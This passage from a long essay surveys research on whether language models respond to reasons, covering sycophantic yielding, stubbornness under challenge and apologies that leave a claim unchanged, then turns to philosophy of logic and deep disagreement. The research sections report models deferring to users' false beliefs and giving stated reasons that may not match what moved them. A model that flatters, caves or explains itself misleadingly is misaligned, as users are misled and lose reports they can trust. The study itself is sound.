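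Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest that factual sycophancy comes from the same process that lets models usefully revise their answers in light of information that comes up in a conversation. On their account, it occurs when this process gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence behind it warrants. In their experiments, models still deferred when no user's approval was at stake. If they are right, a model that gives way is more like a gullible person than a flatterer, because it responds to reasons but gives too much weight to the fact that somebody said something.

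### What "Are you sure?" does

A challenge that gives no reason can still help a model correct its mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write a reply before choosing again. With a limit of 96 tokens (word fragments) per reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers, and with a limit of 1,024 it corrected 43%. The share of correct answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8% to 14%.

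Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of first answers that were correct, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of correct answers that it drops, then accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

With the longer replies, Qwen3-4B started with 66 correct answers out of 100. When challenged, it corrected about 15 of the 34 wrong ones and dropped about 9 of the 66 correct ones, for a net gain of about 6. The challenge helps only while the model's initial accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of correct answers it drops. For these figures, that threshold is about 76%. Challenging a model that is nearly always right therefore tends to lower its accuracy, unless it hardly ever drops a correct answer.

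The user gave no reason in any of these exchanges, so the model must have corrected its errors through its own second attempt. A pupil who finds a slip after her teacher says "Check that again" also changes her answer for a reason, though the teacher didn't supply it. But Qwen3-4B also dropped 11% of the correct answers it had initially given with at least 90% confidence. In some of those cases, it may have made a mistake on the second attempt rather than deferred to the user.

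Extra reasoning doesn't always protect a model from a user's error. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models with users who stated a false belief. With reasoning switched on, answers that began as uncertain were more likely to end up agreeing with the user's mistake, at rates of 56.1% for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao. One possible explanation for the contrast is that Lee's challenge named no alternative, whereas a stated belief gives a model a specific claim to argue for.

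The content of an objection seems to matter. *Who Flips?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kaur in which arguments shifted models' positions on political claims, and stronger arguments shifted them further. A model that gave in to any objection regardless of its content would not show that pattern.

### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Users complain both that chatbots won't admit mistakes and that they give in at the first objection. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both tendencies in the same models. The researchers asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. They then sent it advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could choose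 its answer and accuracy. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely, changed its choice in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, even though the visible answer contained no new information about the city. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to a different model, so Gemma was not simply sticking to any answer it was shown. When the researchers replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one in a very easy task, Gemma usually changed the wrong answer, so it was not copying blindly either.

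The researchers measured oversensitivity against Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. An overreaction of that size here would take the model down to about 37%, and it would switch.

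In a choice between two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no effect. Yet when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it usually changed that answer after such advice if its initial confidence was below 77%. This is almost pure yielding, though the only pressure was a sentence about another machine.

Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the effect it should have had. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence against simple sycophancy, which would make Gemma give too much weight to agreement as well as to disagreement. They propose two separate mechanisms, a pull towards consistency with the model's own visible answer and an oversensitivity to contradiction. Gemma also responded to evidence, since it switched answers more often when the adviser was more accurate. But the adviser gave only a verdict and a track record,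 so the experiment didn't test how Gemma would respond to an argument.

The consistency effect may partly explain the result of a study, described by MIT Sloan, in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. This looks like holding out, but it would count as a failure only where the consultants had good grounds for their challenges, which is hard to judge because business cases seldom have a known correct answer.

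### How models handle disagreement

Outside the laboratory, people object to many things besides the truth of a claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into how people disagree in conversation to distinguish six kinds of challenge.

| Challenge | What it targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." |
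| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | Knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Agreement with the field | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Accountability | Possible harm | "That advice could cause real harm." |

The researchers put these challenges to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models, and collected 32,340 replies. Another LLM classified each reply by what happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how it treated the user, and what support it gave.

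The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user, for example by praising the objection, and only 2.3% openly pushed back. About a third contained an apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. When a user doubted the date one model gave for the fall of the Berlin Wall, the model agreed with the user, apologised for the error and gave 1989 again.

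An apology from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it has changed its position. It could also mislead in a way that an open refusal to change would not. If the bridge system thanked the engineer for her point about the rust and then issued the same forecast in different words, she might approve the forecast believing that the system had taken the rust into account.

The kind of challenge also mattered. When models gave advice, they were 9 points more likely than average to keep their recommendation if their evidence was questioned, and 7 points less likely if they were told they weren't qualified. Although challenging their qualifications was more effective, referring a medical question to a doctor may be the right response to that challenge. The models referred users to outside experts or sources in 57% of replies about health advice.

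GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%, though the differences between models didn't follow their general capability. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct and the challenges contained no reasons, so keeping the claim was usually right on those questions. The study is therefore informative about yielding, but it gives very little evidence about whether a model that keeps its claim, as GPT-5.2 nearly always did, would give it up for a good reason.

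That leaves a gap in the evidence about more capable models. Ma and colleagues tested both failures only in models with eight billion parameters (the network's adjustable values) or fewer. Alnasser and colleagues tested larger models from early 2026, but without giving them a good reason to change.

### People who don't argue back

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured changes of opinion on both sides of a conversation. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. A control group read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

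Participants who debated the standard chatbot moved by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard chatbot itself moved by 1.19 points, and a version that had personal information about the participant moved by 1.48. The model mostly moved towards the participant's position, ending up closer to neutral rather than on the other side. Its stance shifted after about 40% of participants' emotional appeals, and personal stories also worked well.

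It's difficult to say whether GPT-4o was right to change its position. These topics have no agreed answers, and a participant's story about fitting community service around two sports and college classes is at least weak evidence that students can find the time. The model had also been assigned its opening position, so dropping it may not have been a change of mind, just as a person who stops playing devil's advocate hasn't necessarily changed his. Still, the results don't fit the common idea that a chatbot's position is fixed.

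That idea affects how people argue. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments run with Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but an LLM wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less, and as a result were persuaded more.

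In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many explained that it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was effectively hard-coded. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in trying to change its mind. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the prediction was wrong, at least for GPT-4o, which changed its position more readily than the people did. Participants may still have been right that AI holds no opinions, since a system without opinions would have nothing to defend and might be very easy to move.

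Other research complicates Tomaino's explanation. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports Tormala and Lu's finding that people are more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. People might therefore be less defensive because they trust the source, not because they think arguing is futile. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The label may matter less when a conversation depends on facts than when it concerns the best time to exercise.

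If Tomaino is right, though, the belief that a system can't respond to reasons does harm even when it is false. An engineer who assumed the forecast was hard-coded wouldn't mention the rust, so the system would have no chance to correct its forecast, and she would never see its answer.

### Stated and operative reasons

Suppose the system withdraws its forecast and says that the engineer's photograph of the rust persuaded it. That may be true, or the system may have reacted to her obvious annoyance and cited the photograph afterwards because it made a respectable explanation. She would read the same words either way. The stated reason, which is the one a speaker gives, can therefore differ from the operative reason, which is whatever actually produced the change.

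To check the system's sincerity here, the engineer needs to know whether the forecast would have changed without the photograph. Some of the experiments made similar comparisons. Gemma's choices depended on whether it could see its own earlier answer, and the models in Ma and colleagues' study used the same evidence less when it was presented as a user's opinion. Being able to see an old answer isn't evidence about a city's latitude, and a model that explained its choice by talking about geography would have left out this influence.

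Reading the system's written reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either, because the text can omit something that influenced the answer. This is possible even when writing helps to produce the answer, as it did in Lee's experiment, where the same model corrected more than three times as many errors when it had room to write.

One reply is that people do all this too. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that when everyone else in the room gave the same plainly wrong answer about the lengths of lines, participants also answered wrongly in roughly a third of trials. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most participants missed the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features found only in the face they had rejected.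 Kumaran and colleagues note that people also stick to their earlier choices. In the conversations analysed in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), both people and models used fallacious reasoning in about one turn in six.

The reply answers the claim that a partner in argument must always know its real reasons or never cave in, since no human would meet either standard. It doesn't show that these failures are as common or as serious in humans as in machines. A man who gives in to a roomful of strangers about the length of a line may not give in to one stranger who suggests a different answer without giving a reason, as the Llama models often did. One person's weakness also affects mainly the people around him, whereas a widely used model may have the same weakness in thousands of conversations on the same day.

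People's stated reasons can also be useful even when they misdescribe how the person reached the decision. If the engineer tells the council that she closed the bridge because of the rust, her colleagues will expect her to treat the next rusty girder the same way, and she may do so partly because she said it. Her explanation becomes a policy that others can hold her to. A model's explanation can be useful in this way only if it affects what the model does later.

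The system is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because the engineer could restart it from the same point in the conversation and change what it is told next. She could give it the photograph with a polite message, then an angry message without the photograph. If the forecast changed only in response to the angry message, she would know that the photograph wasn't the reason. She would need to run each version several times because the output varies by chance, and the county would need a contract that gave her access to the system's inputs and settings.

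## Whether an intelligence could have a different logic

Tests of reason-responsiveness assume that both parties agree about what a good reason is, but an extraterrestrial might not agree with us. Suppose the visitor who examined the girder accepts that the crack is growing and that no bridge with a growing crack in a main girder is safe, but still calls this bridge safe. It may have made a mistake, or "safe" may be a bad translation of its word. More radically, it may reason by rules that contradict human ones. Several philosophers have argued that no being could follow such rules and still be reasoning.

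### Frege's logical aliens

The German logician Gottlob Frege discussed beings with a different logic in 1893, in the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. He was arguing against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people think. As Evnine (2019) explains in *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought*, a believer in psychologism has to read the law "every object is identical with itself" as saying that people can't regard an object as different from itself. Frege replied that being true is different from being taken to be true, since everybody could be wrong about the same thing.

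Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and often led to different results in practice. *What could be the Great Debt to Frege* (Shieh, 2024) traces the name "logical aliens" to a 1986 paper by Thomas Ricketts. Broadview Press' *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (2011) gives "If A and B, then A" as an example of a law they might reject. Such a being could accept that a girder is rusty and cracked but deny that it is cracked. A believer in psychologism could only report that one set of laws holds for the aliens and another for us. Frege wanted to ask who was right, and he called the aliens' condition "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

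James Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, reconstructs Frege's argument about aliens with a different logic as a dilemma. If someone says that the aliens' judgements conflict with ours, they mean that the two can't both be true, so they are already applying a law of logic to both parties. If they say only that the judgements differ, there is no disagreement to report, and nothing shows that the aliens are thinking at all. Conant compares this second case to the moos of two cows, which differ without contradicting each other.

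This argument allows for thinkers who make logical mistakes. Evnine attributes to Frege the view that logic sets norms for thought, and that thought can exist only where it at least partly conforms to them. Similarly, someone who absent-mindedly moves a knight like a bishop, but takes the move back when his opponent objects, is still playing chess, while someone who sees nothing wrong with moving any piece anywhere isn't playing chess at all.

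Frege himself may not have gone this far. He also wrote that although we can't reject a law of logic, we can suppose that other beings do, but not that they are right. This seems to describe beings that think terribly rather than beings that don't think, and scholars still disagree about which he meant.

Conant also argues that Frege can't state his own conclusion, because if "illogical thought" is unintelligible, so is "illogical thought is impossible". In *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, a review of a book about Conant's paper, Nicola Spinelli answers with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between nonsense and absurdity. "But or home" is nonsense because the words don't combine into a meaning. "Round square" is absurd, but people understand it well enough to explain why nothing could be one. The idea of a logical alien seems closer to absurdity than to nonsense. Mathematicians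 often reason about impossible things, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there isn't.

### The wood-sellers

Frege said almost nothing about how his aliens would live. Ludwig Wittgenstein was more concrete in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, where he imagined people who pile timber to various heights and price it only by the area of ground it covers. They justify this by saying that anyone who buys more timber must of course pay more.

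Wittgenstein imagined people who price wood by the area the pile covers, regardless of its height. A cubic metre of wood stacked one metre high covers one square metre. If it is restacked half a metre high, it covers two square metres and costs twice as much. He imagined trying to correct these people by taking a pile they called small and spreading out the logs. They might simply reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. He thought we would then presumably conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment.

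According to Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, the philosopher Barry Stroud thought Wittgenstein wanted a position between Frege's view, on which the wood-sellers are insane, and a form of conventionalism, on which there could be ways of counting and inferring quite different from ours. On Stroud's reading, the wood-sellers seem comprehensible at first but become less so as we try to imagine the rest of their lives. For example, a man might pick up all the wood he can carry, drop it, and find that he had just lifted more than he could possibly lift.

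Whether the sellers have a different arithmetic depends on how one fills in the story. They may be charging for the ground the wood covers, as a car park charges for space. A buyer could then profit by buying tall piles, spreading them out and reselling them, and if the sellers responded by banning restacking, they would show that they understood quantity. But perhaps nobody notices the trick, and the sellers are also baffled when a wide, low pile of firewood runs out as quickly as a narrow, tall one. The more such failures one adds, the harder it becomes to say that they have a different arithmetic rather than hardly any.

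### Why nobody can be argued into a rule

If the visitor won't draw the obvious conclusion about the bridge, the engineer might try to persuade it with a further argument. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford as well as writing the Alice books, showed in 1895 why this can't work. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes a step from a proof by Euclid, which runs roughly as follows:

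- A: Two things that are each equal to a third are equal to each other.
- B: These two sides of a triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it in a notebook, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. But that is another conditional, so the Tortoise has him write it down as D, grants it too, and still doesn't accept Z. Months later they have reached step 1,001, with several million to come.

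Achilles keeps trying to turn a rule into a premise. A premise is something a reasoner believes, while a rule of inference takes a reasoner from some beliefs to another. Here the rule is modus ponens, which allows anyone who accepts "P" and "if P then Q" to infer "Q". Stating the rule as a conditional only adds another belief, and the reasoner still needs the rule to infer anything from it. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* concludes that even perfect axioms are not enough without rules for deducing anything from them. Frege designed his system accordingly. As Conant notes, he wrote its rules of inference in ordinary prose because he thought the system's notation couldn't express them.

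The same thing happens in software. A program could store the sentences "if gauge four reads over 400, close the bridge" and "gauge four reads 430" for years without issuing a warning. Storing a thousand more sentences about what follows from what would make no difference. A programmer would have to add an instruction that combines the first two.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody published a response to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The philosopher Peter Winch later responded that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*). Children learn modus ponens through practice and correction, without having to be convinced of it first. If the visitor lacked the rule altogether, the engineer might be able to train it to follow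 the rule, but she couldn't persuade it to.

The Tortoise has the rule. He makes an ordinary inference when he reasons that he needn't accept Z because he hasn't granted the next conditional. He is a competent reasoner who refuses to take one step, so the dialogue doesn't describe a different logic.

The possibility of a different logic raises an awkward question about how people can justify their own, since any argument for modus ponens has to rely on modus ponens or something like it. Susan Haack pointed out in 1976 that the defenders of a bad rule could do the same. Suppose some beings infer "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q", a well-known fallacy. They could defend their rule with an argument that uses it, and to them the defence would look as good as ours.

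But the two rules would not serve their users equally well. In standard logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever Q is true. The sun is hot, so "if the bridge is cheese, then the sun is hot" is true. The fallacious rule then lets its users conclude that the bridge is cheese. They could prove anything else the same way, including that the bridge is safe and that it isn't. Beings who followed this rule everywhere would believe everything, so their beliefs couldn't help them choose between closing the bridge and leaving it open.

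### Davidson on interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Evnine mentions as a modern example of the view he finds in Frege, approached the question from an interpreter's position. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked how someone could learn to understand a speaker without a dictionary or prior knowledge of the language.

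1. What a speaker says depends both on what the words mean and on what the speaker believes. Suppose the visitor says "orrin" whenever a lorry crosses the bridge. The word may mean "heavy" if the visitor believes that lorries are heavy, or "dangerous" if it believes that they are dangerous.
2. An interpreter can't observe either the meanings or the beliefs directly. At best, she can find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.
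3. She can get from there to meanings only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about those circumstances, and mostly consistent, by her own standards. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He considered it a condition of understanding anyone, not a kindness that interpreters may withhold.
4. A belief is about something only because of its connections with other beliefs. Some ancient people supposedly thought the earth was flat. Davidson asked whether their belief was about this earth at all if they believed nothing else that we believe about it. Even a mistake needs a background of true beliefs.
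5. If an interpretation makes a speaker wrong about nearly everything, or inconsistent throughout, it therefore undermines the evidence that the speaker meant or believed anything.

So no evidence could show that a creature had a mind but wholly different standards of reasoning. Evidence that the visitor's noises didn't fit the world or each other in any way humans could recognise would equally be evidence that they weren't speech. Davidson went further and held that the idea of a completely different conceptual scheme, or way of organising experience, makes no sense.

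One objection is that charity may only reflect the limits of human interpreters. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagined people who never develop mentally past the age of nine. They could never understand general relativity or translate a physicist's account of it, yet the theory would still make sense. Other beings might be as far beyond adult humans as adults are beyond these people. This is a good reply to the claim that whatever humans can't translate isn't language, but a weaker one to the argument about logic, because physicists still make the inferences that nine-year-olds make, along with many more.

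Davidson also considered whether we could learn from someone else that an untranslatable language exists. Suppose we understand Saturnian, and a speaker of Saturnian tells us that he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson answered that we would start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. That seems hasty. If the Saturnian had proved reliable about everything else, and had built ships with the Plutonians, his word would be ordinary evidence, much like a mathematician's word about a proof that an engineer can't follow. Davidson's argument is strongest against the possibility of a mind whose standards differ completely from ours, and much less persuasive against that of a mind humans can only partly understand.

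### Partial differences in logic

Charity requires agreement only on most things, so it leaves room for local differences. In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position or may use the word differently, and we need to share many other beliefs with the friend to decide which. Differences about logic can be just as local, and some already exist among humans.

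Spinelli's example is intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer to standard, "classical" logic. Intuitionists don't accept that a statement is either true or false until there is a proof of one or the other, and they don't in general infer "P" from "not not P". Suppose the engineer argues that if the crack was there before the frost, inspectors have missed it for months and the bridge must close, and that if it wasn't, it has grown alarmingly fast and the bridge must close. She concludes that the bridge must close. Classical logic allows this inference even if nobody can find out when the crack appeared, but a visitor who applied intuitionistic logic to bridges would not accept it in that case.

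The visitor would still grant her a weaker conclusion. Suppose, it might reason, that it is false that the bridge must close. Then the crack wasn't there before the frost, because if it had been, the bridge would have to close. But if the crack wasn't there, the bridge must also close, which contradicts the supposition. So it is not false that the bridge must close. For an intuitionist, this is weaker than saying that it must close.

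In propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a statement has a classical proof exactly when its double negation has an intuitionistic one. The engineer and the visitor could each work out exactly which of their own conclusions the other would accept, so neither would have any reason to doubt that the other was thinking.

In 1985 the logician Vann McGee offered a counterexample even to modus ponens, based on the polls before the 1980 American presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. Someone who had seen the polls could reasonably believe that a Republican would win. They could also believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But that was hard to believe, since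 Carter was far more likely than Anderson to beat Reagan. Many philosophers dispute the example, but none of them concludes that McGee can't reason or doesn't understand the word "if".

Spinelli suggests that the law of non-contradiction is different, because disagreement itself seems to require it. Yet the philosopher Graham Priest has long argued that a few contradictions are true, such as the one produced by the sentence "This sentence is false". He uses a logic in which these contradictions don't imply every other statement, and his critics can still disagree with him. A partner in argument apparently has to treat most contradictions, though not necessarily all, as a reason to give something up.

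### Minsky's scarce resources and isolated ideas

Frege and Davidson made arguments about what would count as thinking, whereas Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked which kinds of mind were likely to develop. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that humans and extraterrestrials could converse if both were willing to cooperate, because they would think in similar ways.

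Minsky first argued from economics. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and has to manage them. According to him, this requires ways of representing objects, causes and goals, and of breaking hard problems into easier ones. He imagined a critic suggesting that aliens might perceive whole scenes at once, without dividing them into things. He answered that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible combinations. A mind that didn't group these features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience.

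His other argument rests on what he called sparseness. He claimed that some ideas resemble no other idea that is comparably simple, so any mind that searches through simple ideas will find exactly the same ones. Arithmetic was his main example. If someone leaves out the number 4, they have to decide what 2 plus 2 is. If they say 5, then 5 becomes an even number, and after enough corrections they have only renamed the ordinary numbers. If they declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 is zero, and 4 plus 5 is 3.

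Minsky supported this with a survey he and his student Daniel Bobrow had made of very simple Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a list of rules. Minsky listed the possible sets of rules one by one and looked at what each machine did. He couldn't get far, because the number of machines grows so quickly. On one common way of counting, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three.

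Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky regarded this as counting. He inferred that any different way of counting would need a far more complicated machine, and that a developing mind would be unlikely to find it first.

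The survey is suggestive, but it falls well short of showing how aliens would think. A machine that keeps adding a mark has only a fragment of arithmetic, with no multiplication and no primes. A different way of writing down the machines might put other behaviour first. Evolution also doesn't try out programs in order of length, since it modifies existing organisms. Even the arithmetic in which 6 is zero is less strange than Minsky made it sound, since people use the same kind, with 7 or 12 in place of 6, for weekdays and clocks. He allowed that such systems had uses in abstract mathematics but called them useless for keeping track of real things, which is true for counting objects such as sheep but not for keeping track of weekdays.

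Human cultures don't all develop exact arithmetic either. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues reported on the Mundurukú of Brazil, whose language had no words for exact numbers above about five. Mundurukú speakers could compare and add large quantities approximately, but they had trouble with exact subtraction with numbers above four or five. Minsky could reply that he only expected intelligent beings to reach arithmetic eventually. That claim is more plausible but much harder to test.

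In *The Contact Hypothesis*, the anthropologist Reed Riner adds to Minsky's case examples of very different peoples who dealt with one another to their mutual benefit, such as the sixteen island cultures of the Kula Ring, a trading network in Melanesia. The examples show that people can cooperate across large differences of language and custom, but they provide little evidence about minds with a different origin, because everyone involved had a human brain. Riner also says that Minsky doesn't make clear whether his universals belong to intelligence or to systems of symbols.

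Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations. He also conceded that beings who had stopped worrying about survival long ago might care about things humans couldn't understand, though he hoped they would still keep accounts of space and time.

### Rescher's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for a nearly opposite conclusion in *Extraterrestrial Science*, his chapter in the collection where Minsky's essay appeared. He argued that a science depends on the inquirers as well as on nature, because their senses, needs and surroundings determine what they notice and which questions they ask. He therefore rejected the common assumption that aliens would share human science because they live in the same universe and obey the same physical laws.

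He imagined jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects to count or measure. They might compare quantities only as more or less, and never develop numbers. Their geometry might concern flexible shapes rather than fixed lengths. Beings who never came across lodestones or lightning might have no reason to study electromagnetism. Such creatures could know a great deal about their world, but human scientists might recognise little of what they knew.

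This is a serious problem for Minsky's claim that every intelligence will discover arithmetic, because his "economics" argument assumes a world of separate things worth counting. Minsky could answer that creatures that never learned to count would be unlikely to build a spaceship or a radio transmitter, so humans would be unlikely to meet them. He had defined intelligence partly by the ability to solve problems of that kind. But that reply is about which aliens might contact us, and it does not answer Rescher's point about the variety of possible minds.

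But Rescher's creatures do not obviously have a different logic. Suppose one of them, examining the girder, could judge only whether one strain was greater than another. If it found more strain this week than last week, and more last week than in spring, it would still have to conclude that there was more this week than in spring, or its comparisons would be useless to it. The engineer could hold it to that inference. She would find it much harder to explain why she wanted the crack measured in millimetres, and they might still disagree about what sort of evidence to trust, as people with the same logic often do.

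## Disagreements in which the standards of argument differ

Two parties can share a logic and still disagree about what counts as evidence or whose interests matter. Fogelin (2005) argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, that argument cannot settle some disagreements of this kind.

Fogelin's model of a successful argument was a conversation on a shopping trip. A driver explains his route by saying he wants to pick up the fish last. His passenger says they should go to the supermarket last so the ice cream doesn't melt. He objects that the traffic that way is terrible at this time of day, and she reminds him that it's Saturday. These remarks work as reasons only because both of them already know the same roads and prefer fresh fish to rotten fish, which they hardly ever need to mention.

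Fogelin called an exchange "normal" when the parties share many beliefs and preferences, along with procedures for settling disputes. Two people who disagree about a baseball statistic, for example, can look it up in the record book. He thought argument is impossible without this shared background. In a deep disagreement the parties lack it because they hold conflicting framework propositions, which are the claims each takes for granted and argues within. They may still use words like "proof" and "therefore", but to no purpose, and they can persuade each other only by means other than argument.

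This claim is stronger than saying that some arguments never end. It also comes in degrees, since Fogelin said that argument becomes impossible to the extent that its context becomes less normal. He didn't think deep disagreements were common, or that they affected everything the parties might discuss. Someone who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near might still be an expert on short-term leases.

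Whether a disagreement is deep doesn't depend on how heated it is. Deep disagreement also differs from stubbornness. Someone who calls a man pig-headed accuses him of resisting reasons he would accept if he had less at stake, and so assumes that the two sides share common ground. In a deep disagreement, both parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. They can answer every ordinary criticism and agree on all the facts without getting any closer to agreement on the issue itself. Fogelin's examples were abortion and racial quotas. He thought that opponents of quotas assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups have them too.

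### Hinge propositions

Fogelin took his thesis from *On Certainty*, the notebooks Wittgenstein wrote at the end of his life. Wittgenstein observed that people can doubt some things only because they don't doubt others, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. His examples of these hinge propositions include "I have hands" and "I have never been to the moon". *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement* (Pritchard, 2021) lists four features of our commitment to them. We are as certain of them as of anything, we don't choose them, we seldom put them into words, and we don't give them up when we notice we have no grounds for them.

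The engineer could look down to check that she has hands, but she is no more certain of her eyesight than of her hands. If she woke in hospital after a car crash, looking would make sense. A proposition can therefore be a hinge in one situation and open to ordinary doubt in another. Wittgenstein compared hinges to a riverbed, partly hard rock and partly sand that the water moves.

Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. If we call them wrong, he asked, aren't we just attacking their practice from the standpoint of our own? He would give them reasons, but doubted the reasons would go far enough. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion," he wrote, giving the example of missionaries converting natives.

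The oracle example is weaker than it looks. Hitchcock (2020), in *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, notes that in a dispute about the temperature at which water boils, the oracle's followers could put a thermometer in a pan, with the oracle's permission if necessary. They could also say which subjects the oracle has authority over and what it advises about physics. Applying the idea of hinges to politics is also questionable. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, points out that Wittgenstein was writing about claims that make no sense to deny, such as "I have two hands", whereas people can reasonably doubt either side's claims about quotas.

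### What makes a disagreement deep

In *What is Deep Disagreement?*, Ranalli (2018) uses the example of two neighbours to compare the two main ways philosophers have developed Fogelin's idea. Henry believes on the authority of the Bible that the earth is at most 6,000 years old, and Richard believes on the authority of geology that it is far older. On one account, their disagreement is deep because their hinges conflict. On the other, it is because they hold different basic principles about evidence. Richard thinks people should base beliefs about the distant past on the fossil record, and Henry thinks they should base them on scripture.

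*The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* (Melchior, 2024) quotes four conditions for deep disagreement from Michael Lynch, who defends the account based on principles. First, the parties want the same thing from inquiry, such as true beliefs. Second, their principles recommend different methods, which can produce incompatible beliefs. Third, they accept no further principle that would settle the matter. Fourth, each can defend their own principle only with a circular argument, as Richard would if he used geology to show that geology is reliable.

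Ranalli objects that the third condition makes deep disagreements impossible to resolve by definition, when philosophers are trying to find out whether they can be resolved. The account also has trouble with moral disagreements, since two people might both rely on moral intuition and still disagree about whether persons have moral status. The hinge account covers such cases more easily, but if reasons cannot support or undermine hinges, it has to explain why Henry and Richard both think they are offering evidence.

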